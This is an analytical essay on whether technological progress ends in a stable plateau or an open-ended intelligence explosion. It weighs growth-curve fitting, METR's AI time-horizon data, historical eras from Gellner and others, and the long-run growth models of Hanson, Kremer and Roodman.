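# Whether technological progress ends in a stable plateau or an open-ended intelligence explosion

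## The question and the growth curves it turns on

Technological progress is the growth over time in what people can do with their tools, techniques and institutions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), counts language and double-entry bookkeeping as technology, along with tractors. For most of human history this growth was too slow for anyone to notice within a lifetime. It has been fast since the Industrial Revolution, and people who study the long run disagree about where it leads. Some expect technology to reach a maximum, followed by a final, stable era. Others expect progress to keep accelerating, with no end in sight, as artificial intelligence (AI) takes over the work of improving AI.

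Two terms make the views easier to compare. General conditions are the basic features of life that most people in a period share, such as income per head, lifespan, kind of work and pace of change. A homogeneous era is a long period in which general conditions vary little compared with how much they change at its beginning and end.

The plateau view then comes down to four premises:

1. The human past falls into a few homogeneous eras: hunting and gathering, farming, industry.
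2. Technology drives the change from one era to the next.
3. Technology, or what people can make with it, has a ceiling.
4. Reaching the ceiling fixes general conditions.

A technological ceiling that fixes general conditions would be enough to produce a stable last era, whatever the past was like. The claims about history serve as evidence that a ceiling would fix those conditions. If life stayed much the same whenever technology did, that is some reason to think it would do so again at the ceiling.

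The claim that technology drives the change is probably the safest of the four. Bostrom credits technology with a large part of the long-run trends in population, life expectancy, education, living standards and work. One can agree without being a technological determinist, and he allows that if history were rerun, the Industrial Revolution might have been quite different or might not have happened. The step from a ceiling to fixed conditions is less secure, because Bostrom compares technology to the ground rules of a game, and people can play many different games under the same rules.

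The open-ended view needs only two premises:

1. Growth in technology feeds on itself, because better technology makes it easier to develop more.
2. No ceiling binds in any period that matters.

The statistician I. J. Good gave the AI version of this in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), points out that Good tacitly assumes each new system can build a better one. An intelligence explosion is rapidly accelerating growth in AI capability caused by AI systems improving AI.

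Good's argument doesn't rule out a ceiling. The open-ended view can take a strong form, in which there is no ceiling, or a weak form, in which the ceiling is too far off to matter for planning. The weak form and the plateau view both accept that technology has a ceiling, but they disagree about how high it is, how soon a civilisation would reach it, and what life would be like afterwards.

### Three curves from the same starting point

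Much of the argument depends on which curve one fits to past growth. Here, A is the quantity that is growing, such as the size of the economy or the capability of an AI system, and dA/dt is the speed at which it grows at a given moment.

Exponential growth follows dA/dt = kA, where A is the growing quantity and k is a constant. A grows at a constant percentage rate, like money at compound interest, so its doubling time stays the same.

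Hyperbolic growth follows dA/dt = kA^r, with r greater than 1. The percentage growth rate rises as A rises, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. With r = 2, each takes half as long. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into a finite time, and in the model A goes to infinity at a definite date. Growth that does this is called singular growth, and hyperbolic growth is the best-known kind.

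Logistic growth follows dA/dt = kA − kA²/K. The second term slows growth, but it has little effect while A is small compared with K, so the curve at first looks exponential. Growth is fastest at half of K, the inflection point, and then the curve flattens towards K, its ceiling. *models of singularity extended abstract* (2011) surveys several models, including a version of this curve for the whole of history, with a very brief steep stretch between a pre-technological state and a maximally advanced one.

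In the table, all three curves start at 1 with k = 0.1 per year. The hyperbolic curve has r = 2, and the logistic curve has a ceiling of 100.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.22 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 2.00 | 1.64 |
| 9 | 2.46 | 10.00 | 2.42 |
| 10 | 2.72 | infinite | 2.67 |
| 20 | 7.39 | – | 6.95 |
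| 50 | 148 | – | 60 |
| 100 | 22,026 | – | 99.6 |

An observer in year 2 whose measurements were off by a few percent could not tell which of the three curves growth was following. The hyperbola is the first to diverge. The exponential and logistic curves stay within about 6% of each other for twenty years but eventually differ by a factor of more than 200. Estimating the ceiling is harder still, because the logistic curve has slowed only slightly by year 20. Raising the ceiling from 100 to 1,000 changes that year's value only from 6.95 to 7.34, so an observer would need precise data to estimate the ceiling even to within a factor of ten.

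A hyperbola can also be the start of an S-curve. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity. The usual claim is that a hyperbola might fit well for a while, and because it is so steep, capability could grow enormously in a short time before the curve flattened.

A growth rate can keep rising without ending in a singularity. Growth is super-exponential if its percentage rate keeps rising, and hyperbolic growth is only one example. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, concluded that even small increasing returns tend to produce radical growth in the models then available. This is true of the hyperbolic equation, where any r above 1 leads to infinity at a finite date. But Ord shows that the result depends on the form of the equation. Suppose some measure of AI capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the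 month after. If the pattern continued, the measure would grow as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which eventually exceeds any exponential but is finite at every date.

Whether a curve reaches infinity depends on the total time it spends across all levels of A. Fast growth over one range can offset slow growth over another, or the reverse. Ord therefore concludes that nobody can confirm or rule out an explosion from a finite stretch of data without strong assumptions about the form of the equation. He still treats signs of increasing returns as weak evidence for an explosion.

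### What happens when people fit the curves

Cook (2025), in *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, generated points from a logistic curve and used a standard fitting program to try to recover its parameters. With points only from the left of the inflection point, the program failed to find an answer. With points reaching a little past it, estimates of the parameter of interest ranged from about 0.83 to 1.70. The range narrowed to between 0.90 and 1.18 only when the points extended further to the right.

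Epidemics are a less artificial example. According to *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021), which covers forecasts of the COVID-19 pandemic among others, S-curve forecasts typically put the start of the slowdown close to the date of the forecast and are very uncertain about the final level.

A similar problem arises in forecasting AI progress. The research nonprofit METR measures AI systems by their 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, based on how long it takes human experts, that a system completes half the time. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Between 2019 and 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR fitted an exponential rather than a logistic curve because its researchers had seen no sign of slowing, and because tiny differences in the early data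 of an S-curve produce very different estimates of its ceiling.

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve to 15 leading models released up to November 2025. They got an inflection point of 6 June 2025, which had already passed. Their curve ran much closer to the data points than METR's exponential, but they conceded that the comparison was unfair because METR had fitted the logarithm of the time horizon, while they had fitted the time horizon itself. They argued that the data alone could not rule out either curve, and did not claim to have shown that progress was levelling off. Their second model multiplied separate S-curves for basic ability and trained reasoning, and its forecast stayed close to METR's until about July 2026.

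The simple S-curve failed sooner than that. A logistic curve is symmetric, so its ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point. GPT-5, which OpenAI released two months after the fitted inflection date, had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, which puts the ceiling under five hours. In March 2026 METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, METR estimated the model's time horizon to be at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Even the bottom of that interval is well above the ceiling. Like the epidemic forecasts, the S-curve put the slowdown too close to the present.

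METR's time-horizon data rule out one S-curve but leave many others possible. A logistic curve with its ceiling at a year of human work would fit the same points about as well as an exponential does. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 26 AI systems, up to and including Mythos, and did not challenge the exponential trend. METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, so the series is not much help in judging what came next.

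Whether growth looks exponential also depends on the units. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating for chess players. But Ord notes that Elo is a logarithm of playing strength, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Nguyen and Fithian found something similar in METR's series on the length of tasks AI systems can complete. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for the systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Exponential growth in task length therefore does not necessarily mean exponential growth in intelligence.

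### What "plateau" can mean

The word plateau is a source of confusion too, because people use it for at least three things.

On the plateau view, technology reaches a lasting state in which its level no longer rises appreciably.

It can also mean a constant growth rate, which is very different. Bostrom notes that the world economy has grown roughly exponentially since the Industrial Revolution, doubling about every 20 years. If growth continued at the pace of the half century before he wrote, the world of 2100 would be almost 50 times richer than the world of 2007. Pace of change and income are both general conditions, but steady growth keeps only the pace uniform. Anyone who calls the industrial era homogeneous therefore has to say which measure they mean.

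A plateau can also mean constant living conditions, which can persist while other things grow. By Bostrom's figures, the human population rose fortyfold, from about 5 million 10,000 years ago to 200 million in the year 1, and that growth is compatible with hardly any change in how each person lived. Conversely, laws, beliefs and family life can all change while tools stay the same.

The stability of a plateau also depends on where technology stops. At the technological maximum, which Bostrom calls technological maturity, a civilisation has obtained all the important capabilities that technology could give. Technology stays at that level because nothing important is left to invent. A plateau below the maximum needs another cause, such as a shortage of resources or a worldwide ban on research, and lasts only as long as that cause does.

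Bostrom sorts humanity's possible futures into four families: extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. In recurrent collapse, civilisation repeatedly falls and rebuilds within a fairly narrow band of development. In a plateau, technology stays near its present level, or rises well above it but levels off before it fundamentally alters the human condition. In posthumanity, technology does fundamentally alter the human condition. Bostrom counts any one of several large changes as sufficient, such as a population above a trillion or a life expectancy above 500 years, and does not require changes to human biology.

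Bostrom's plateau lies below the technological maximum. The EA Forum's *Long-term future*, a short reference page, instead describes it as a level beyond which no further advance is feasible. Bostrom thinks a plateau below the maximum is unlikely because further advance seems possible, and he doubts that technical difficulty or a collective decision to stop would hold technology back permanently. He also suggests, in his Technological Completion Conjecture, that a civilisation that never effectively gives up research will eventually obtain every important capability that can be obtained.

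Bostrom would count a civilisation that reached the maximum and stopped there as posthuman, unless it left most of its new powers unused. He would also count one in the middle of an intelligence explosion as posthuman. His fourth family therefore includes both the plateau view's last stable era and the open-ended view's endless acceleration.

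## Whether past eras were homogeneous

The plateau view starts from the claim that people have lived in only a few ways, each for a long time. The philosopher and social anthropologist Ernest Gellner gave a clear version of this claim in *Plough, Sword, and Book* (1988). Heller's *#37 Gellner's Fundamental Structure of History* reprints the pages where Gellner sets out three stages: hunting and gathering, agrarian society and industrial society.

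Hunter-gatherers have little or no means of producing and storing wealth. They live on what they find or kill, in small societies with little division of labour. Agrarian societies produce and store food, tools, weapons and other goods. They can grow very large and tend to develop elaborate ranks and trades. In an industrial society, only a minority of people produce food, and production depends on technology that keeps growing.

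Gellner distinguished farming from industry by the kind of discovery behind each. Farming rested on the single discovery that people can produce food, and other inventions came only occasionally. Industry rests on the discovery that people can keep raising output by investigating nature systematically and applying what they learn.

DeLong's *An Appreciation of: Ernst Gellner* compares Gellner's three stages with the four of the Scottish Enlightenment: hunting, herding, agrarian and commercial society. Gellner thought his scheme much more useful than its rivals, but he also thought that such schemes are more or less useful rather than true or false. A scheme can be useful for sorting societies even if life changed a good deal within each period, so its usefulness doesn't show that the periods were homogeneous, as the plateau view requires.

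He also denied that any law forces a society through the stages. Societies can get stuck in any of them. He thought a direct jump from hunting to industry was inconceivable, and that a slide backwards was possible but rare. Nobody planned the two great transitions, because people living in the old order could not foresee the new one. Once industry existed somewhere, though, other societies could see its power and copy it on purpose.

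The economist Robin Hanson also fits a growth rate to each era, but he is more interested in how people changed. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he describes foragers as living in small, mobile, fairly egalitarian bands. Farming brought property, war, inequality and stronger pressure to conform, which religion helped enforce. Hanson thinks that as industry made people rich, this pressure weakened and they drifted back towards some forager attitudes. If so, attitudes are still changing within the industrial era.

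### What stayed the same

Gellner sorted societies by how they make a living, so we should expect work to look similar within each of his stages. A better test of homogeneity is whether other features of life also stayed the same.

The strongest case for homogeneity is income per head in the farming era. Gellner argued that agrarian societies placed a high value on having children because they wanted labourers and soldiers, so population tended to grow until it pressed against the available resources. If those failed, people starved. A better plough or crop mostly led to more people, each about as poor as before.

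Suppose land is fixed and total output is A√N, where A is the level of technology and N is the number of people. Income per head is then A/√N. If population grows whenever income per head is above a subsistence level s, and shrinks whenever it is below, population settles where A/√N = s, which means N = (A/s)². Doubling A therefore quadruples the population and leaves income per head at s. The square root is only for convenience, since any formula in which extra people lower output per head gives the same result for income.

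World population rose from about 5 million at the start of farming to roughly 600 million in 1700, a factor of 120. In the model, this growth requires an elevenfold improvement in technology, which does not raise the average person's long-run income.

The economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates in *Contours of the World Economy* (2007) fit this picture fairly well. Between the year 1 and 1820, world output rose more than sixfold and population more than fourfold, but income per head rose by less than half. Income per head then rose almost tenfold by 2003. The fit is partly circular, because Maddison had little direct evidence for the early dates and relied on an assumed subsistence level. Even near subsistence, incomes could swing for long periods. After the Black Death killed a large share of England's people in the 14th century, labourers' real wages rose to roughly double their earlier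 level and fell back only as the population recovered.

Income stayed flat throughout the farming era because population growth absorbed the gains from improving technology, so the era isn't an example of a technological plateau. This mechanism breaks down where population stops responding to income in this way, as Gellner thought it had under industry. The anthropologist and historian Alan Macfarlane recalls Gellner arguing that production now grew exponentially and population only linearly, the reverse of what Thomas Malthus had feared. Macfarlane at first found this too optimistic, but the two centuries of rising income since 1820 support Gellner's view.

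Lifespan was also low and fairly flat. Life expectancy at birth was probably around 30 years for foragers and farmers alike, largely because so many children died, and it is now above 70. The number of past eras therefore depends on which features one compares. Foraging and farming look like one long era with a single break at its end if one compares income and lifespan, but they are clearly two eras if one compares work or the size of settlements.

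### What varied

Political form is much harder to fit into the scheme. Gellner called the diversity of hunting and agrarian societies "bewilderingly wide". He thought that how a society makes its living determines its problems but not its solutions. Reviewing *Plough, Sword and Book* in the London Review of Books, the sociologist W. G. Runciman listed societies that the three stages gloss over: nomadic pastoralists, city states, mountain cantons, and gardeners who sometimes produced as large a surplus with digging sticks as other people did with ploughs.

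The pastoralists and gardeners are hard to fit into the classification, since they made their living by neither hunting nor plough farming. City states and mountain cantons show that people with agrarian technology could govern themselves in very different ways. A defender of the stages can reply that the stages are ideal types, simplified models that no real society has to match, and Runciman accepts that Gellner meant his picture of agrarian thought this way. But an ideal type can't be evidence that conditions were uniform, because the uniformity comes from the author's own simplification.

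Past eras were only partly homogeneous in belief. Gellner found that literate agrarian societies, whether Christian, Confucian, Buddhist, Islamic or Hindu, had a class of learned specialists who lived off other people's labour and drew their authority from fixed doctrine, though the doctrines differed greatly. Runciman thought Gellner exaggerated the contrast with modern thought, because Greek and Chinese thinkers were more scientific than Gellner allowed and modern people rarely reason like experimenters outside a few areas of life, such as the laboratory.

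Gellner's account of the move to industry also shows that "homogeneous" can mean either alike across a society or unchanging over time. In a passage quoted in Reviews in History, he described a change from stable technology, stable faith and a culture divided by rank to an unstable mix of occupations and a homogeneous culture. Industrial people need a shared culture because they must communicate with one another. An agrarian society could thus look much the same a century later even if its lords and peasants had little in common, while an industrial society can give everyone the same schooling and still make half their jobs obsolete within a generation. The plateau view is about sameness over time, which a shared culture does not guarantee.

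### Whether people noticed change

In *Visions of the Future* (1995), the economist Robert Heilbroner divided history into the Distant Past, Yesterday and Today, according to what people expected of the future. In the Distant Past, from prehistory to about the 17th century, people expected material life to stay as it was. During Yesterday, from about 1700 to the mid-20th century, people in the West came to expect improvement. Heilbroner attributed this expectation to science, capitalism and the idea that the people were masters of their own destinies. He described Today as a period of anxiety, which he connected with events such as Hiroshima and Chernobyl.

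The first part of this is easy to believe. If population rose 120-fold in a little under 10,000 years, it doubled about every 1,400 years on average. Over a 60-year life, population would have grown by 3%, and technology by even less. Plagues, wars and varying harvests would have hidden a trend that small.

Still, people could expect no change even while change was happening, if it was hard to see or unwelcome. Publishers Weekly's *Visions of the Future* summarises the argument that societies before the modern era preached acceptance of the status quo. Gellner similarly noted that some agrarian orders seemed designed to keep out disruptive inventions. People who had reason to want stability may have taught others to expect it.

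Heilbroner's dates also don't match Gellner's stages. Optimism began to spread around 1700, before most people had seen a factory, and faded in the middle of the industrial era. It also spread unevenly. In much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, material conditions and people's picture of the future changed relatively little during Heilbroner's Yesterday.

### The trouble with the industrial era

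The industrial era isn't homogeneous by most measures. Income and lifespan have risen through most of it, and occupations have kept changing. Gellner included constant change in his definition of industrial society. A steady pace of growth doesn't support the claim that conditions stay the same between transitions.

The industrial era might still count as homogeneous, because the definition compares change within an era to the change at both ends, and nobody yet knows how this era will end. If the next transition is big enough, the period from steam engines to the internet might seem to have changed little by comparison, much as the period from clay tablets to the printing press does to many people now.

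That might turn out to be right, but it can't support a forecast today. It assumes a huge coming transition to show that the industrial era is homogeneous, while the plateau view uses the homogeneity of eras as evidence about what is coming. Comparing the industrial era with what came before doesn't help either, because average income started rising around 1800 and kept rising, rather than jumping to a new level and settling there.

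So the first premise holds for some features of the farming era and perhaps of the foraging era, where the evidence is thinner, but it mostly fails for the industrial era.

### History as a passage between two stable states

Other writers reached the idea of a last, static era by thinking of history itself as a short disturbance between two long periods of calm. Augustin Cournot, a French mathematician, economist and philosopher, set out a version of this view in his 1861 *Traité* on the fundamental ideas of science and history, which Arénilla quotes at length in *The Twilight of History*.

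Cournot thought that civilisation gradually replaces instinct with reason and living movement with calculable mechanism. In the historical phase, a chance event such as a lucky birth or a lost battle can influence everything after it. He expected society to become more like statistics, where chance cancels out over many trials. Administrators would count and weigh the masses, "pen in hand", and work out the results in advance. Politics would shrink as administration grew, until history was no more than "an official gazette" of regulations, statistics and appointments.

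Cournot's final state is stable, but it is not obviously a plateau in technology. He used "civilisation" to mean the things in society that can go on improving with no limit that anyone can determine. Upheaval disappears in his final state, but improvement could continue, so his picture is compatible with the open-ended view of technology.

Arénilla, writing shortly after Richard Nixon met Mao Zedong in 1972, thought events were proving Cournot right. Part of the evidence was the economist John Kenneth Galbraith's claim that the large industrial economies of the United States and the Soviet Union were converging on planning by experts. The Soviet Union collapsed less than twenty years later, which is hard to reconcile with Cournot's picture of history as an official gazette.

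Roderick Seidenberg, an American architect, offered a darker version in *Post-Historic Man* (1950). As Elwell summarises it in *Roderick Seidenberg & Post-Historic Society*, Seidenberg argued that instinct and custom governed human beings for perhaps a million years, during which little changed. Intelligence then began to compete with instinct, and history is the five or six thousand years of that struggle. Intelligence wins through organisation, which creates the need for more organisation. When a company organises, its workers have to organise to bargain with it, and someone then has to coordinate the two. As organisation spreads, individuals have less room for choice. Change slows over many generations and ends in an "icy fixity" that might last as long as prehistory did.

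Seidenberg knew that change was speeding up in his own day, and thought its pace might not have peaked. In effect, he described the whole of history as an S-curve that levels off because of organisation rather than a shortage of things left to invent. In *Anatomy of the Future* (1961), he again treated change as a temporary stage before stability.

Seidenberg's grounds for expecting a slowdown are thin. He appealed to diminishing returns, the second law of thermodynamics and Goethe's remark that trees do not grow into the sky. At most, these suggest that growth must stop at some point, not that it will stop soon or that organisation will stop it. Organisations also run research laboratories, whose purpose is to produce change. Elwell, who is sympathetic to Seidenberg, observes that knowledge has accumulated even faster in the seventy-odd years since his first book. The theory is compatible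 with that, but also with almost any other rate of change before the end.

The German sociologist Arnold Gehlen popularised the idea in West Germany under the name "post-histoire". Ernst Müller (2021), in the journal *Forum Interdisziplinäre Begriffsgeschichte*, collects Gehlen's definitions of "crystallisation". A field of culture has crystallised when people have developed all the basic possibilities it contained. Fundamental change then becomes less likely, although superficial variation may become more frequent and faster. Gehlen's standard example was modern art, whose possibilities he thought artists had worked out by about 1910. He later applied the idea to religions and political systems, but left out the economy.

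Gehlen's reasoning resembles the case for a technological maximum. Both assume a fixed stock of important possibilities that people eventually exhaust, but it is hard to know when that has happened. In 1961 Gehlen couldn't survey art that nobody had made yet, and he could call anything new that did appear superficial. He also had a political motive, since a culture with no fundamental alternatives left has no room for socialism, and Müller treats the term as partly a polemical tool for making that argument.

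Niethammer (1989), in *Reflexions sobre la posthistòria*, found that writers on post-histoire generally expected growth, technical progress and rising consumption to continue, but feared a loss of meaning. This counts against the plateau view, because if the basic forms of a culture can stay fixed while its technology advances, stable conditions are no sign that technology has reached a ceiling.

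Gehlen drew on Seidenberg and repeatedly credited Cournot with the idea of post-histoire, so the three are not independent sources. Niethammer, however, thinks Gehlen never read Cournot.

### From three eras to a last one

The inference from the past to a final era goes roughly like this:

1. The past consists of a few long eras with stable conditions, separated by short transitions.
2. New technology caused the transitions.
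3. So conditions stay stable when there is no major new technology.
4. At the technological maximum there will be no more major new technology.
5. So conditions at the maximum will stay stable for good.

The argument depends mostly on its third step, which rests on at most three cases. Under a rule proposed by Pierre-Simon Laplace, if something has happened in s of n trials, and nothing was known beforehand about how likely it was, the chance of it happening in the next trial is (s + 1)/(n + 2). If all three past eras were homogeneous, the chance that the next one will be is 4/5. If the industrial era wasn't, the chance falls to 3/5. These numbers aren't worth much, because the rule treats the eras as repeated trials with the same underlying probability, which they plainly aren't. But even on generous assumptions, three cases leave the conclusion far from certain.

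The same rule also counts against the claim that the next era will be the last. Foraging and farming both gave way as the dominant way of life, and on a record of two out of two, the chance that the next era to be tested will also give way is 3/4. Past eras might be evidence that another era is coming, but they can't be evidence that it will be the last. That part of the argument depends entirely on the claim that technology has a ceiling.

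No past era shows what happens at a technological ceiling, because none reached one. Foragers still had things to discover when some of them began to farm, as did farmers when industry began. Those eras were long because people made important discoveries slowly and, in the farming era, also because population growth used up the gains. If a society with nothing important left to discover were stable, it would be for a different reason.

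Counting societies instead of eras gives many more cases to compare, since there have been thousands of agrarian societies and farming arose separately in several parts of the world. Industry is less helpful because it began in one place and spread largely by imitation. The comparison suggests that a shared way of making a living keeps average income and the main kinds of work within a fairly narrow range, while politics and religion vary widely. The inductive argument can support a similar claim, that fixed technology would probably keep some general conditions stable and let others vary.

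The lengths of the three eras are also a poor basis for predicting the next one, since they give only two ratios and the industrial era is unfinished. Foraging was the only way of life for most of the roughly 300,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed, farming dominated for about 10,000 years, and industry is some 250 years old. If that pattern continued, the next era would last less than a decade, which is closer to an intelligence explosion than to a stable plateau. According to Runciman, Gellner thought the one safe prediction was that the next trend would not simply continue the slope of the last.

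## Separate growth eras or one continuous acceleration

The rate of economic growth in each era is a better basis for comparison than the era's length. It can be estimated using gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. The economy grows far faster now than it did ten thousand years ago, but researchers disagree about how it sped up. Growth may have jumped a few times from one steady rate to a much higher one. Or it may have been speeding up all along, with the farming and industrial revolutions as fluctuations in one continuous acceleration that historians have divided into eras.

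### Hanson's growth modes

The best-known case for jumps is Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000). Hanson defines a growth mode as a period in which the world economy grows at one roughly constant rate. He started from the economist Brad DeLong's estimates of world product, which rest mostly on population estimates, and replaced the oldest figures with newer ones. This gave him 54 data points covering two million years.

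His first model adds up several exponential curves:

Y(t) = c₁·2^(t/D₁) + c₂·2^(t/D₂) + …

Y is world product, each D is a doubling time, and each c sets a curve's starting size. A fast-growing sector can begin too small to measure, remain a small part of the economy for thousands of years, and then outgrow the rest. After that, the whole economy grows at that sector's rate.

Four exponential curves fitted well, with doubling times of about 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. Hanson interpreted three of them as hunting, farming and industry. The 58-year curve seemed to be needed only because industry took over more gradually than adding the other three curves together allows.

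So he replaced the sum with a formula that can make each transition fast or slow. It combines an old mode x and a new mode y as (x^a + y^a)^(1/a), which economists call a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. If a is 1, this is ordinary addition. If a is very large, the result is the bigger of the two, so the economy switches at once. If a is well below 1, the modes complement each other and the transition is slow.

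The fit gave a = 2.4 for farming, which makes sense because farming and hunting competed for the same land and labour. It gave a = 0.094 for industry, which Hanson attributes to better farming freeing workers for industry and industry supplying farms with better technology.

| Mode | Doubling time | Largest part of the economy from | Growth in world product | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
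| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 8.9 doublings | about 150-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 doublings | about 250-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | over 9.2 doublings | about 140-fold |

The speed-up for hunting is measured against the evolution of animal brains, whose maximum size doubled about every 34 million years. A doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of almost 12% a year, faster than the world economy has ever grown. In the model, the economy is still partway through the transition to industry.

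The CES model's average error is 1.7%, compared with 1.8% for the sum of four curves and 10% for the best hyperbola, which goes to infinity in 2004. But the CES model has eight adjustable parameters and a simple hyperbola has two or three, so we should expect the CES model to fit more closely even if growth was one noisy acceleration.

Hanson forecast the next mode by assuming that its speed-up would resemble a past one. Dividing the 6.3-year doubling time by each of the three past speed-ups gives a new doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. If a mode with a 2.3-week doubling time became noticeable in 2041 and hit no limits, by 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

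That range is much too narrow. It rests on three ratios, one of which is about brains rather than economies. The same method applied to the sum of four curves gives anything from about two and a half weeks to four years. The forecast also changed between versions. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, from June 1998, Hanson (1998) expected a doubling time between one month and four years. In the abstract of another version, Hanson keeps the three modes but describes the next doubling time as "measured in days, not years". This is close to the 2000 figures, since 1.3 weeks is about nine days.

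Hanson also checked what his models would have predicted from data up to 1900. World product grew 37-fold over the following century. The sum of four curves predicted 35-fold growth, while the CES model, which he prefers, predicted only 22-fold. More recently, the CES model has overpredicted growth. Its fitted values imply that output should have grown by a factor of about 2.7 between 2000 and 2019, but it only doubled. Part of the gap comes from DeLong's series, which includes a rough allowance for better and more varied goods. Applying the same allowance after 2000 would raise the actual growth factor to about 2.3.

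The hunting mode is based on very little data. Hanson had two population estimates for dates before 10,000 BC, about 10,000 people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BC. Growing from 10,000 people to the roughly 4 million alive in 10,000 BC takes 8.6 doublings, or one every 230,000 years. The fitted doubling time therefore follows mostly from the endpoints.

Neither early figure is reliable. David Roodman points out in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) that the older one comes from genetic evidence about the ancestors of people alive today, which can't be used to estimate how many other people there were. The half-million figure seems to contain an arithmetic error, because the area and population density behind it multiply to 9.65 million.

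The separate-eras view must also explain why new growth modes appear. Roodman objects that a sum of exponentials, taken literally, implies that every later mode already existed on a small scale and was growing two million years ago. Hanson suggests that a new mode becomes possible only once the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. Some economists have formally modeled similar ideas. In Day and Walter's *Economic Growth in the Very Long Run*, population, technology and social infrastructure interact in several phases, and the model economies can switch from one phase to another or collapse.

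### One accelerating curve

The idea of a single curve is older. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. Population models usually assume that crowding slows growth. The three researchers argued that human beings are different because they can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may grow faster. Their fitted equation was

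N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is world population and t is the year. It missed the estimates by about 7% on average. Because the exponent is so close to 1, the population roughly doubles each time the remaining time halves, and it becomes infinite late in 2026. The paper gives the date as Friday, 13 November, which was von Foerster's birthday.

The actual population in 2026 was about 8.3 billion. According to Time magazine, von Foerster never really believed in an infinite population. His equation did work well for a while. For 1990 it gives 5.0 billion people, and there were 5.3 billion. But for 2020 it gives almost 27 billion, when there were fewer than 8 billion. It also fails for the distant past, because it puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began.

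In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer gave a clearer explanation of why growth might follow such a curve. More people have more ideas, better technology feeds more people, and those people have still more ideas. The subsistence model of the farming era shows how this produces a hyperbola. In that model, population is proportional to the square of technology. Now suppose that everyone has the same chance of inventing something, so that technology grows at a percentage rate gN, where N is population and g is a constant. Population then grows at twice that rate, 2gN, which gives

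dN/dt = 2gN²

which is the hyperbolic equation with r = 2. The argument depends on a special feature of ideas. Two farmers can't use the same plough at once, but any number of them can use the idea of a plough.

Kremer also cited a natural experiment. Around the end of the last ice age, rising seas cut the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island off from the Old World. If more people means more ideas, the larger regions should have been more advanced when Europeans began arriving around 1500. Their levels of technology did roughly follow their size, and the people of Flinders Island, the smallest region, had died out. This pattern is suggestive, but it rests on only five cases, and the Old World had other advantages, such as more animals that people could tame.

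Roodman added random shocks to this kind of model, so that a plague or a lucky invention could change everything after it. In simplified form,

growth rate of Y = sY^B + δ + random shock

Here Y is gross world product, s is the rate at which the economy reinvests, and δ stands for depreciation and is usually negative. B measures how much faster a bigger economy grows. If B is 0, growth is exponential, and any B above 0 produces a hyperbola. Using data from 10,000 BC to 2019, Roodman estimated B at 0.55, so doubling the economy raises its growth rate by a little under half.

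*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) uses a growth model to replay history from 10,000 BC with different random shocks. In one of twenty runs the economy explodes by 3000 BC, while in others it still hasn't done so by AD 5000. Actual history stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the runs. In runs that start from 2019, the median date for infinite output is 2047, give or take 16 years, and the chance that it never happens is about 1 in 10⁶⁹.

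That last number depends on the model being right, and Roodman doesn't think it is. He takes the infinity as a sign that the model leaves out something that starts to matter as growth speeds up, such as the time inventions take to spread. When he added natural resources that the economy could deplete to a related model with several inputs, it produced a collapse instead of an explosion.

The random-shock model's forecasts for the last two centuries are also wrong in both directions. When Roodman fitted the model only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of its forecasts. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile of forecasts based on earlier data. Three high values in a row suggest that industry broke with the past, as Hanson's account implies.

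Since 1990, the economy has grown more slowly than the model predicts. A smooth hyperbola with B = 0.55 that reaches infinity in 2047 implies growth of about 6.5% a year in 2019 and almost 9% in 2026, but actual growth has been around 3%. The median forecast date for the explosion also moved from 2031, using data through 2000, to 2047, using data through 2019.

### What the ancient data can show

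Growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution on either account. If the continuous view is right, growth should also have been speeding up for thousands of years before that. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, looked for this earlier acceleration and found very little evidence of it.

In one test, Garfinkel used population estimates up to 1700 and assumed that the growth rate was proportional to P^b, where P is population. A b of 0 means steady exponential growth, and a b of 1 means the hyperbolic growth described by von Foerster and Kremer. His estimate of b ranged from about −0.2 to 0.5, so the data were compatible with steady growth. He concluded that a single transition around the Industrial Revolution explains the record at least as well as a long acceleration does.

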